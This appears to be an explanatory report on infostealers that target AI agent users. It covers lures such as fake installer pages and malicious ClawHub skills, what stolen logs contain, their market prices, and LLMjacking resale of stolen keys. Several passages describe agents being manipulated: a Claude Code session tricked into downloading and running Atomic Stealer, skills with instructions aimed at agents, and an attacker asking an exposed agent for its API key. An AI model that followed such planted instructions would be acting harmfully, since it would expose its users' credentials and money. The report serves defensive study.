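### Did Hudson Rock's forecast come true?

In its February post, Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would "likely release dedicated modules" for agents such as OpenClaw, as they had done for Chrome and Telegram. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026), published on 12 March, still describes infostealers adapted to OpenClaw's data as a future possibility. Kynx, with its component for AI tools, existed by 3 June at the latest, so a dedicated module for coding tools appeared less than four months after Hudson Rock's prediction.

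Hudson Rock's January post is less reliable than its February account, which describes a real infection. In the January post, which ends with an invitation to book a sales demonstration, the company wrote that it was already "seeing specific adaptations" to Clawdbot in RedLine, Lumma and Vidar. However, the features it described were general ones, such as the ability to collect chosen files and update the list of targets remotely, which would have let those families take an agent's files without adapting. Three weeks later, when the company examined an actual theft, it found no module for OpenClaw and described such modules as a future development.

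The forecast has not yet come true for OpenClaw, which doesn't appear in the table above. Nearly every entry there is a tool for developers. This may partly reflect where analysts have looked, since Rubín was mainly studying coding agents. Criminals may also prefer to target developers, who tend to have access to more valuable systems, or a general sweep may already get them enough of OpenClaw's data.

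The published findings on Amatera, Kynx, Remus and Aoki establish what the malware is designed to take, but they don't trace a set of agent files from a particular person's computer to a thief who used them. Stealer logs could supply some of the missing evidence. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes logs containing AI session tokens and API keys. Rubín advises against taking comfort from a product's absence from today's target lists, because criminals can add it once it has enough users or buyers start asking for its data.

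## How does the malware reach people who use agents?

People who use agents get infostealers in the same ways as everyone else, often by installing pirated software. In 2026 criminals also used AI tools as bait, through fake installation pages, fake code repositories and malicious skills. In at least one case, a coding agent itself downloaded and ran the malware.

### Pirated software and game cheats

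One customer affected by the Claude account thefts blamed a pirated game. Cracked programs, game cheats and other unofficial downloads have spread infostealers for years, and none of them depends on AI. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a recent example in which the pages led visitors to an infostealer. Developers use both sites for AI work, but the fake pages targeted gamers.

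Stealer logs are the best evidence of which lures work. Many contain a screenshot the malware took at the moment of infection, which often shows the fake installer or download page the victim had just opened. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) studied 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025. A language model briefly described the bait in each infection, such as the name and version of a cracked program, and a second model identified the brand the bait imitated. Each log comes from an infected machine, so the study counts only successful lures.

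The most common bait was KMS, a tool for activating Microsoft software without paying, with 3,049 infections, followed by Grand Theft Auto with 2,623. The top ten brands were all ordinary software or games and accounted for 34% of infections. Fortnite came tenth with 697, so if the model sorted the logs correctly, no single AI brand accounted for more than about 1.3%. The model was less reliable for rare brands, and some AI tools may be among the other 9,299 brands in the data. A bigger limitation is that the logs predate OpenClaw's popularity by several months.

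Ruellan also grouped infections into campaigns. GitHub appeared in 22 of the 49 campaigns aimed at gamers, so criminals were already using the site before AI bait appeared there. Campaigns that imitated ordinary software infected nearly two thirds of their observed victims within ten days, which leaves little time for a public warning to help.

### Fake installation pages and "leaked" code

EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes a campaign that the company identified in early March. The criminals manipulated search results so that developers looking for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, saw a fake installation page above the real one. The page asked them to paste one command into a terminal, the window where developers type instructions to the computer. The command installed the real Gemini CLI and ran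 an infostealer at the same time, so developers got a working tool and had no obvious reason to be suspicious. On 30 March someone registered addresses for a similar copy of Anthropic's Claude Code page, and EclecticIQ is almost certain that the same group did this.

Developers commonly install tools by pasting a command, so the web address was the main clue that something was wrong. AI was only part of the campaign. EclecticIQ traced more than 30 related addresses, including some that imitated the password manager KeePassXC, the programming platform Node.js and the cryptocurrency Monero, and one that misspelled OpenClaw.

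The malware also did not look for AI data in particular. EclecticIQ lists browsers, workplace chat apps, VPN settings and cryptocurrency wallets among the malware's targets, but no AI tools. As in the Amatera campaign, the attackers used Claude Code as bait but did not target it.

On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally included Claude Code's source code, about 512,000 lines, in a public release. Within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, fake GitHub repositories were offering the "leaked" code, and some appeared near the top of Google's results. The download contained Vidar, the infostealer that Gal suspected in the OpenClaw theft, and GhostSocks, a program that lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

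The criminals could move this quickly because they only had to give their existing malware a new name. Trend Micro thinks the same group had been running the operation since February under more than 25 brand names. It found 38 differently named archives that all led to the same malware. AI tools, including OpenClaw under its current and original names, were the largest category, but other archives were disguised as trading bots, voice changers and a YouTube downloader. The company also found 104 repositories that were created within a week of the leak and used related keywords, and it confirmed that two delivered malware. Most of the others were presumably plain copies of the leaked code.

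Attackers have also used editor extensions as bait. Hudson Rock's *AI Agents’ Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer* (2026) covers research by the password-manager company 1Password into a fake extension for the code editor VS Code that posed as Moltbot, OpenClaw's name at the time. Despite the headline, the post describes an extension rather than a skill and gives no download figures.

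### ClawHavoc

Skills are a good way for criminals to spread malware, because a person who installs one already intends to let the agent use someone else's code and instructions. OpenClaw users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills.

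The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and he checked every finding himself. Koi (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly the same trick. Their professional-looking descriptions listed another program as a prerequisite for the user to install, and that program was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, one of the six families Anthropic later named.

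The fake skills covered subjects likely to attract people with money or valuable accounts. Of these, 111 were for cryptocurrency, 17 were for Google's office software, and 57 offered YouTube tools, which presumably had wider appeal. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

One skill outside the main campaign stole credentials without an infostealer. It posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its API keys and sent the contents to the skill's author. Hudson Rock also states that the infostealer RedLine searches for the agent's settings, and publishes a target list that names Clawdbot, but doesn't identify a malware sample to support either. The weather skill is firmer evidence that by the start of February somebody had written code specifically to steal OpenClaw's credentials.

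Counts of the malicious skills vary. Koi raised its total to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's count on 5 February was higher, at 1,184, because it searched the marketplace's history and included skills that ClawHub had since removed. Two accounts had published 90% of those 1,184, so the large totals come from mass uploading by very few people.

Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account that were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. This total is a poor guide to the number of victims, because downloading a skill wasn't enough to infect a computer. The user or the agent also had to follow the skill's instructions and install an extra program.

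ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Three led to Mac infostealers, including a pair from mid-May that repeated the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged. The other two used people's agents for financial schemes. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it checked, so we can't calculate what share were malicious. A scanner that misses a near copy of a well-known attack will probably miss new attacks too.

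### FakeGit and TrojanPony

FakeGit was a much larger operation, though most of it had nothing to do with agents. Island, which makes a web browser for companies, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Public catalogues of AI tools listed these more than 600 times, so a user could come across one without searching GitHub. Some of the instructions were written for agents, so an agent looking for a tool might choose a malicious one on its user's behalf.

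The operators copied real projects and created fake developer profiles, according to The Hacker News (2026). The download contained SmartLoader, a program that stays on the machine and fetches other malware, such as the infostealer StealC.

Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, not just the AI repositories. *FakeGit Malware* (Blake, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that this figure counts download events. The number of infected machines could be far smaller, because one person may download a file several times, automated programs constantly download from GitHub, and many people never open what they download.

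The TrojanPony campaign, which the company AIR Security documented on 26 November, was harder for users to notice than ClawHavoc, whose victims could at least have wondered why a YouTube tool needed a separate program. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that criminals published altered copies of popular coding skills in 487 GitHub repositories over about five months. The copies did everything the originals did, and three security scanners passed them as clean. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) also covers the campaign.

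### How common are malicious skills?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to find out in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on another marketplace, SkillsMP, on 12 February 2026. Automated searches for code and text that handle credentials narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with Claude Code and a set of fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to the skill responsible. Each skill ran three times in normal use and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it had to read. Of the skills tested, 1,427 did something suspicious. Three researchers compared the behavior of each of these with its description, and judged 907 harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious.

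The 83 malicious skills make up about 0.5% of the sample, which suggests roughly 830 across the whole marketplace. This estimate may well be too low, because the first search would miss a malicious skill that never mentioned credentials. At least one of the 83 contacted the same server as ClawHavoc. In another case, the same malicious code had spread to 70 repositories under 15 skill names.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills from public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. The total number of skills was also growing quickly, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean a larger share were malicious.

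| Counted by | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
| Antiy | ClawHub's history, to 5 February | Not stated | 1,184 |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, 12 February | 17,022, chosen at random | 83 (0.5%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 (about 8%) |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | Public repositories, first half of 2026 | 900,000 | More than 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

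ClawHub's share of malicious skills is so high because a few accounts flooded a small, new marketplace within days. For skills in general, a share below 1% is more plausible. Even that rate could matter to someone who installs dozens of skills, though the risk depends heavily on which ones they choose and from where.

### Skills that leak secrets by mistake

The 437 vulnerable skills didn't infect anyone. Most, 352, exposed secrets in their output, typically because the developer had printed a key while testing and forgotten to remove that line. This would be a minor fault in an ordinary program, but an agent reads the output of the skills it runs. The key therefore enters the conversation, where a prompt injection could extract it, and may also end up in the saved transcript. In 107 skills, the published code itself contained a credential, which usually exposes the developer's account rather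 than the user's.

Chen and colleagues reported all the affected skills. SkillsMP removed the 83 malicious ones, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code. But GitHub users often make their own copies of a project, called forks, which don't change when someone corrects the original. The researchers found that more than 50 forks still contained credentials removed from the originals. A developer who has published a key therefore has to cancel it as well as delete it from the code.

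A later study found far fewer leaks through printed output. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Software flagged 2,511 skills in which a credential might reach the output. The researchers checked the 433 that looked most likely to leak and confirmed 22 leaks. Most of the others they checked printed something harmless, such as the name of a key or a masked version of it. The researchers estimated about 125 more leaks among the remaining flagged skills, based on a sample.

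That comes to about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 2.1% in the SkillsMP sample. The gap is too large to be chance, because the upper end of the ClawHub estimate's margin of error is only about 0.6%. Differences in method probably explain it. Chen and colleagues ran the skills and could catch secrets that appear only at run time, while Li and colleagues searched for leaks by reading code, which misses some of these. The SkillsMP tests also included hostile instructions, and 237 of the 437 vulnerable skills leaked mainly in response to them. ClawHub's skills may also differ from those on SkillsMP.

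The studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest, since both find that the great majority of skills don't print secrets. Chen and colleagues state that debug logging accounts for 73.5% of vulnerabilities, but that is a share of the individual faults in the 437 vulnerable skills, not of all skills.

Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 ClawHub skills have instructions that include a genuinely risky installation step, such as downloading a script and running it without reading it. Their study concerns careless developers rather than criminals, but it also helps explain why the ClawHavoc trick worked. If ordinary skills ask for risky steps, a malicious skill that asks for them won't look unusual.

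### When the agent runs the installer

On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect detected Atomic Stealer on a customer's Mac. A Cursor session running Claude Code had downloaded and started the malware. The download came from a web address already linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, so Field Effect concluded that someone had tricked the user into giving the agent malicious instructions. Field Effect didn't publish the user's request, and the exact wording of the deception is unknown.

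The malware collected browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for servers and cloud services, and uploaded them less than two minutes after the first download. It also showed a fake system message asking for the Mac's password, which may have given the user a second chance to notice the attack. Afterwards it installed another program that would keep running on the machine.

Someone who asks an agent to follow a troubleshooting guide may never see the command that they would at least have to look at if they pasted it into a terminal themselves. The attack is also harder to detect because coding agents normally download files, change permissions and read many documents. Field Effect calls the technique apparently new, and one case can't show how common it is.

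Malware can also reach careful users through genuine software. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. Avoiding fake pages and misspelt names does not protect users when the real package contains the malicious code. Developers may not know they have such a package, because other software often installs it automatically.

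### Are agent users infected more often?

No public data shows whether infostealers infect people who use agents more often than similar people who don't. The reports describe lures, malicious files and downloads, but hardly any give the number of people infected. Comparing the risk would require infection rates for both groups.

Stealer logs cover only infected machines, so they can't show on their own whether people who use agents are infected more often than others. That also requires knowing what share of all computers have an agent. If an agent were on 5% of infected machines, its users would be at average risk if it were also on 5% of all computers, but at two and a half times the average risk if it were on only 2%. Nobody has published the percentage for infected machines or for all computers.

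The rate may be higher for agent users because they encounter fake skills and installation pages that other people have no reason to visit, as well as common lures such as cracked games. Antiy argues that technical skill can increase the risk, because an inexperienced user may give up when a page asks for a terminal command, while an engineer follows the instructions out of habit. However, many agent users are developers, who may be less likely to download cracked software and more likely to work on a computer that their employer monitors. There are no figures to support either argument.

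An antivirus company could get closer to an answer, since its software can detect which customers have an agent installed and which encounter an infostealer. It would have to compare developers who use agents with developers who don't. Otherwise, a high rate of encounters among agent users might only show that developers install a lot of software.

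## What do stolen logs contain, and how is it turned into money?

After an infostealer uploads a victim's data, someone has to find the parts that are worth money. Most of a stealer log consists of saved passwords, cookies and autofill details from the browser. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* gives an average of 87 stolen credentials per infected device. ReliaQuest, another security company, found logins for online business software in 61% of the logs it analysed in 2025, and single sign-on logins, which give access to several services, in 77%.

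AI credentials are a smaller and newer part of what stolen logs contain. In September 2026, Okta and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, each published figures on them.

### What Okta found in 5,871 logs

The free logs that Okta examined were released on 2 August 2026 and held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. One was a Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The download contained Remus, an infostealer that looks for AI tools, and the computer's log included ChatGPT session data.

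Okta searched the files with its own text patterns, which pick out session tokens by their format, and with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets and can test whether they still work. For each provider, Okta counted the unique tokens, the machines they came from, and the tokens that had not expired when the logs appeared. The table gives the results for seven of the ten providers Okta lists.

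| Provider | Unique session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines (share of 5,871) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 (71%) |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 (30%) |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 (7%) |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 (4%) |
| Gamma (AI presentations) | 160 | 131 | 154 (3%) |
| Notion (workplace notes) | 90 | 79 | 86 (1%) |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 (0.4%) |

Google and Microsoft dominate the table because each uses one login for all its services. Okta's search can't distinguish someone who only reads Gmail from someone who uses Gemini all day, because both have the same kind of token. The Amazon row likewise mixes shoppers with customers of Amazon's cloud. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens depends largely on counting every Google login as an AI-related token.

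The Anthropic row is more informative, since Anthropic sells little besides Claude. About 7% of the machines held a Claude login of some kind. Only 29% of the Claude tokens were unexpired, compared with 94% of Google's, presumably because Google's tokens last longer.

OpenAI is missing from Okta's table because it uses a different token format. Many websites issue JSON web tokens, which contain the user's permissions, and OpenAI encrypts its version. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 555 unencrypted ones that probably belonged to AI services. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to replay it. Across both formats, 1,843 tokens had not expired.

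The unencrypted tokens can also help a thief after they expire. Okta found 44,791 of them for services of all kinds, and 17.7% contained a readable name, email address or phone number. These details link a real person to a particular service, which is useful for phishing.

TruffleHog also found 24 API keys that still worked, or about one for every 245 machines. The keys were for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq, which runs AI models on its own chips, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one key.

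The table counts only browser cookies, so it leaves out tokens that a coding agent keeps in its own files, and the Cursor figure in particular may be far too low. The sampled logs were also free, and sellers have little reason to give away their most valuable ones. They may already have used or sold the best credentials in the logs they do give away, so fresh paid logs may well contain more working keys.

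### Why an unexpired token may not work

A token can stop working before its expiry date if the user signs out or the provider ends the session early, but the date in the stolen copy stays the same. Okta says a thief would "in theory" try the unexpired tokens first. Some of those may already have stopped working, so the 164 for Anthropic are an upper limit on the accounts a buyer could have opened with them. Later that month Anthropic began signing out customers whose sessions had been hijacked, which would have disabled some stolen tokens before they expired.

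A service may also detect that a session has moved to another country or device and ask for a new login. Criminals have tools meant to hide such changes, so the check doesn't stop all of them. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that many sellers of AI logins offer software that checks whether a stolen session is still valid, which suggests that many of the tokens don't work.

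### Wiz's figures on stolen secrets

IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports on Wiz's study of secrets that NordStellar, a threat intelligence company, had found on infected machines. Credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, made up 46% of the secrets, and Google Cloud credentials made up 13%. GitHub tokens accounted for roughly 10% and AI platform credentials for about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys.

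Okta's percentages are shares of machines and Wiz's are shares of secrets, so Okta's finding of Amazon tokens on only 4% of machines can be consistent with Wiz's much higher figure for Amazon. If 95 of 100 infected machines held only ordinary browser logins, and the other five belonged to developers who each had ten cloud keys and one AI key, cloud keys would be on 5% of the machines but make up 91% of the keys. Wiz's 5% for AI platforms therefore doesn't show what share of victims had an AI account.

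The two companies also counted different things in different places. Okta's main table covers browser sessions posted in one Telegram channel, and many of the victims may have been gamers. NordStellar describes its arrangement with Wiz as a way to warn Wiz's customers about stolen cloud keys, other secret keys and company logins. Those customers are businesses that run their systems in the cloud. If the data comes mainly from their employees' machines, it will contain AWS keys more often than data from infostealer victims in general.

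Wiz also found that three malware families, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, were behind 85.7% of the incidents. SOCRadar's logs from 2025 were about as concentrated, with StealC in third place instead of Vidar. All three of Wiz's families are general-purpose infostealers, so they probably collected most of the AI keys in its data while searching for secrets of any kind. GitHub credentials are a more established target than AI keys, and about half of all infostealer families now collect them.

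### What a log costs

Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected prices from Genesis Market, which sold browser data from infected machines until the FBI seized its website in 2023. Their data covers about half a million machines listed between April 2019 and May 2022. The median asking price was $5, and 91% of the listings cost between $1 and $20.

The researchers also checked that these listings came from infostealers. They compared Genesis listings with 1.8 million victim records from logs that criminals had released for free, looking for the same unusual combinations of websites. Of 2,116 listings distinctive enough to compare, 106 matched. The true overlap must be larger, because the test worked only for people with very uncommon accounts.

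On Genesis Market, the asking price rose only slightly with the number of services the victim used. A straight-line fit gave a base price of $6.26 plus five cents for each service, so an extra hundred services would add about $5. The victim's country made no difference.

A single stolen account cost about as much as the full log from an infected machine. On Database Market, which sold accounts one at a time, the median price in a sample of 599 listings was $7. The average Genesis listing covered 48 services, so a buyer could recover its price by reselling one or two of the accounts, provided there was demand for them.

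In the first half of 2025, the usual price of a log on Russian Market, by then the leading shop for stolen credentials, was around $10, according to Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025). Prices there had ranged from $1 to $100 over the years, depending on the victim's location, the quality of the browser session and whether the logins worked. The site listed more than 180,000 logs in those six months, which would have sold for about $1.8 million if all had sold at $10.

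The newest prices come from a marketplace that Hudson Rock found advertised on criminal forums. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) reports that logs there start at $0.25. Each log comes with a description of the machine's likely owner, their employer and the accounts worth buying. Buyers can search these descriptions in ordinary language. One listing offered a log from the front-desk computer of a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies, for $10.

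The operator claims to have tens of millions of logs. Hudson Rock hasn't verified that number or confirmed that anyone has completed a purchase, but it matched several of the advertised logs to its own records. Some came from machines infected less than a day earlier. The profiles save buyers much of the work of reading logs, but the descriptions may be wrong and still need checking.

The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes a Windows infostealer that uses several language models to rank stolen data by how much money it could bring. The malware sends the assessments to its operator through Telegram.

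Some AI accounts cost much more than a log. AI companies give vetted security teams accounts with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work, and criminals want them. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who first asked $140 for such an account and later up to $600, citing high demand. The same seller offered API keys at 80% below the official price. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify these offers, and the seller may not have had any accounts to sell.

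| For sale | Asking price | Where and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from one machine | Median $5 | Genesis Market, 2019–2022 | Nurmi and colleagues |
| One online account | Median $7 | Database Market, 2021–2022 | Nurmi and colleagues |
| Data from one machine | About $10 | Russian Market, first half of 2025 | Rapid7 |
| Data from one machine | From $0.25 | Unnamed marketplace, November 2026 | Markovic |
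| AI account for vetted security teams | $140, later up to $600 (unverified offer) | Criminal forum, 2026 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices on different sites, so they don't show whether log prices have risen or fallen. No listing gives a separate price for an agent's files, so the listings don't confirm or refute Symantec's claim that criminals value AI credentials as highly as payment cards.

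### Reselling AI access

A thief with a stolen account or API key for an AI service can use the service or sell access to it, which is called LLMjacking. The Hacker News compares this to secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, which also leaves the victim to pay for the computing.

Providers charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, measured in small chunks that are also called tokens. According to Unit 42, many providers set no usage limit and bill at the end of a cycle, so a thief can run up large charges before the owner sees them.

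Much of the resale goes through websites that Unit 42 calls transfer stations, many of them advertised on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. The customer buys credits from the station and sends it a request. The station forwards the request to the official provider using one of the many keys it holds, then passes back the answer. Customers are often developers who want a lower price. Others live in places where the provider doesn't sell its models.

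A station would lose money if it bought access at full price and resold it at a discount, so many operators turn to stolen credentials, according to Unit 42. Operators can also buy logins to companies' developer accounts, which are more useful than a single key because the holder may be able to create new keys and remove spending limits. Sophos, another security company, saw two new forum members offer access to AI models, and both offers quickly attracted interest. One of them included keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

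Low prices alone don't prove theft, however. Kirk reports discounts of 70% to 90% and describes a second source of cheap access, the free credits that cloud companies give to new customers and startups. Some resellers open large numbers of fake accounts to collect them. A setup mistake in one reseller's service let Kirk's team at Okta see that it had nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, the team logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 network addresses.

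*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an even larger discount at one reseller, which charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the Chinese model GLM. The official price was $1.12, about 21 times as much. But anyone can download GLM and run it on their own servers, so the reseller didn't need a stolen key. Unit 42 warns that some stations pass requests to a weaker model than the one advertised, or search customers' conversations for sensitive data.

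Heavy use of a stolen key may start days after the theft. In October 2026, breaches at several AI developer platforms gave thieves another source of AI access. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) traced what happened to two companies' keys. Someone tested both within half an hour of the theft. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

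Then somebody made about 800,000 requests with one of the keys in thirty hours, before the victim's side shut the key off. About 90% of the requests succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models, which are among the more expensive. An owner who had noticed the small unexplained requests could have cancelled the key before most of the cost built up.

### Where the large bills came from

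Okta introduces its study of infostealer logs with three losses. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits and a software architect got a $25,000 bill. At least two of these losses probably didn't involve an infostealer.

The $600,000 case evidently concerns METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents in March on a personal cloud server that stored an API key. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the researcher's AI-written app turned off the login and left the server open for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used the key for three weeks.

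METR didn't notice sooner because its normal work uses enormous amounts of AI, and the key had no spending limit. The credits would have cost roughly $600,000, but the AI company had given them to METR for free. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to advanced models. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

The loss of nearly $1 million matches one that Unit 42 describes, in which the owner accidentally exposed the credentials and thieves connected them to a transfer station within minutes. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering such charges. Kirk dates the architect's $25,000 bill to April but doesn't say how the thief got in.

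Maruccia reports a similar case from February 2026 in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Three developers in Mexico said that someone had used their Gemini API key to run up the $82,000 bill in two days, and that Google had offered no reduction. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of them.

These cases show how much a stolen key can cost its owner, however it was stolen, but they are poor evidence of how much infostealers have cost AI users. The hijacked Claude sessions are better evidence because Anthropic linked them to infostealers, but the published reports give no total. A stolen subscription login may also cost its owner less than a stolen API key, because a subscription normally has a fixed allowance, while charges on an uncapped API key can keep growing.

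The thief also earns much less than the owner loses. At the 80% discount advertised by the seller ReliaQuest described, $600,000 worth of usage would bring in $120,000, or less if some of it went unsold.

That is still much more than the $10 price of a log that might contain a key. Logs stay cheap partly because few of them contain a working key. If Okta's rate of one key per 245 machines held for paid logs, a buyer choosing at random would spend about $2,450 to get one, and it might have a low spending limit. Sellers can also search the logs first, remove the keys and sell them separately, which would help keep down the price of the remaining logs.

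### Attacks that run on stolen keys

A criminal can also use a stolen key to attack somebody else. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Pogorelec, one seller there offered a program that uses AI models to search other people's computers for weaknesses. The buyer supplies a list of targets, a spending limit, and stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the keys' owners pay for the scans.

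The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight can't verify the number, which comes from the seller's own dashboard, and a "finding" may be a minor fault that doesn't give an attacker access. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling keys just to run such tools. Other attackers may already be making victims pay for their attacks. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that victims paid for most of a ten-day campaign.

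Kirk points out that running an attack through a stolen AI account also makes it harder for investigators to trace the attack to the person responsible.

The forum posts give mixed signals about future demand for stolen keys. Discussion of AI grew by 45% over the period, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, probably in part because of police action and moves to private channels. Interest in models that anyone can download also rose sharply, because no company monitors how people use them on their own servers. ReliaQuest sees the same preference among criminals, who complain that the leading commercial models refuse too many requests. If this preference continues, hackers may have less use for stolen keys. Transfer stations would be less affected, because their customers often just want the best commercial models at a lower price.

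### Getting into other systems

A log can also give a criminal access to the victim's work accounts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes one such attack on the telecoms company Orange Spain. In 2023 an infostealer took an employee's login for RIPE NCC, the organisation that manages internet addresses in Europe. The account had a weak password and no two-factor authentication. The attacker used it to change settings that direct internet traffic to Orange's network, and the company's internet service was down for three hours.

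Gen Digital warns that thieves could use an agent's stored keys to get into code repositories, databases and cloud services. A buyer looking for a way into a company may value a stolen ChatGPT account more for its conversations than for access to the AI service.

Evidence of such break-ins is much stronger for ordinary logins than for agents, because investigators haven't linked any of the agent thefts described earlier to a break-in.

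## Does gathering credentials in one place make a machine more valuable to attack?

Credential concentration means keeping the credentials for many services in one place, so that one theft exposes them all. An agent's files can hold keys to half a dozen services, along with notes on what each service contains. Rubín considers this the main change that agents bring to infostealer infections. But infostealers already took most of what was worth taking from a computer, so it isn't obvious how much an agent adds to the danger.

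### A formula for the value of a log

The expected value of a stealer log is what a buyer would earn from it on average, over many similar logs:

V = (p₁ × y₁) + (p₂ × y₂) + … + (pₙ × yₙ) − C

Here n is the number of credentials in the log. For each credential, p is the chance that it still works when the buyer tries it, and y is its yield, or what the buyer would earn from it if it works. C is the cost of sorting the log and using its contents, mostly the buyer's time. V is the buyer's average profit before paying for the log.

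Suppose a log contains 40 browser logins, each with a 10% chance of working and a yield of $1 if it does. They bring in $4 on average, so if sorting and using the log costs $3, its net value V is $1. If the log also contains an API key with a 50% chance of working and a yield of $20, V rises by $10 to $11. Because one key can be worth more than all the browser logins together, the number of credentials is a poor guide to a log's value.

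The formula simplifies by treating each credential separately. An attacker who steals both a password and a cookie for the same account can profit from that account only once, while some credentials are worth more together than separately.

### What an agent could change

An agent most directly increases n, because connecting it to a service often creates a credential that did not exist before, such as a bot token or a new API key. On Genesis Market, though, each extra service added only about five cents to a machine's asking price. Nurmi and colleagues also found a few listings priced as high as $350, which a longer list of services alone does not explain. Their data ends in 2022 and covers mostly browser logins, and a cloud key may well be worth much more than another shopping account.

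Agents can also make stolen credentials more likely to work. Nurmi and colleagues describe stolen access as a perishable good that criminals must sell before it stops working. Browser sessions end and people change their passwords, but an API key created for an agent usually lasts longer than either. Storing the key in a readable file also makes the thief more likely to get a usable copy.

Context can both raise the buyer's yield and reduce the work of sorting through stolen accounts, because it shows which account is most valuable. Rubín thinks a transcript could provide information that would otherwise take an attacker days to collect, though no published study has measured the time saved.

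Keeping credentials on one computer can lower the chance of losing any of them but raise the chance of losing them all. Suppose Carol, the freelance developer from the earlier example, keeps her six credentials on six separate computers, each with an independent 5% chance of infection in a year. She has about a 26% chance of losing at least one credential and roughly one chance in 64 million of losing all six. If she keeps them all on one laptop with the same 5% chance of infection, both chances are 5%.

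Carol loses an average of 0.3 credentials a year whether she keeps them all on one laptop or spreads them across machines. If the harm from each lost credential adds up, putting everything on one laptop makes losses rarer and larger but doesn't change the average harm. The average rises if losing several credentials together does extra damage, which is plausible when one of them is for email, because other services send their security warnings there. The average could also fall a little, since Carol would have only one infection to clean up after.

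Part of C is fixed for each log, because the buyer has to open and sort it however many good credentials it contains. Getting six good credentials from one log therefore takes less work than getting them from six. Concentration can make a log more valuable to a criminal even when the victim's average loss stays the same.
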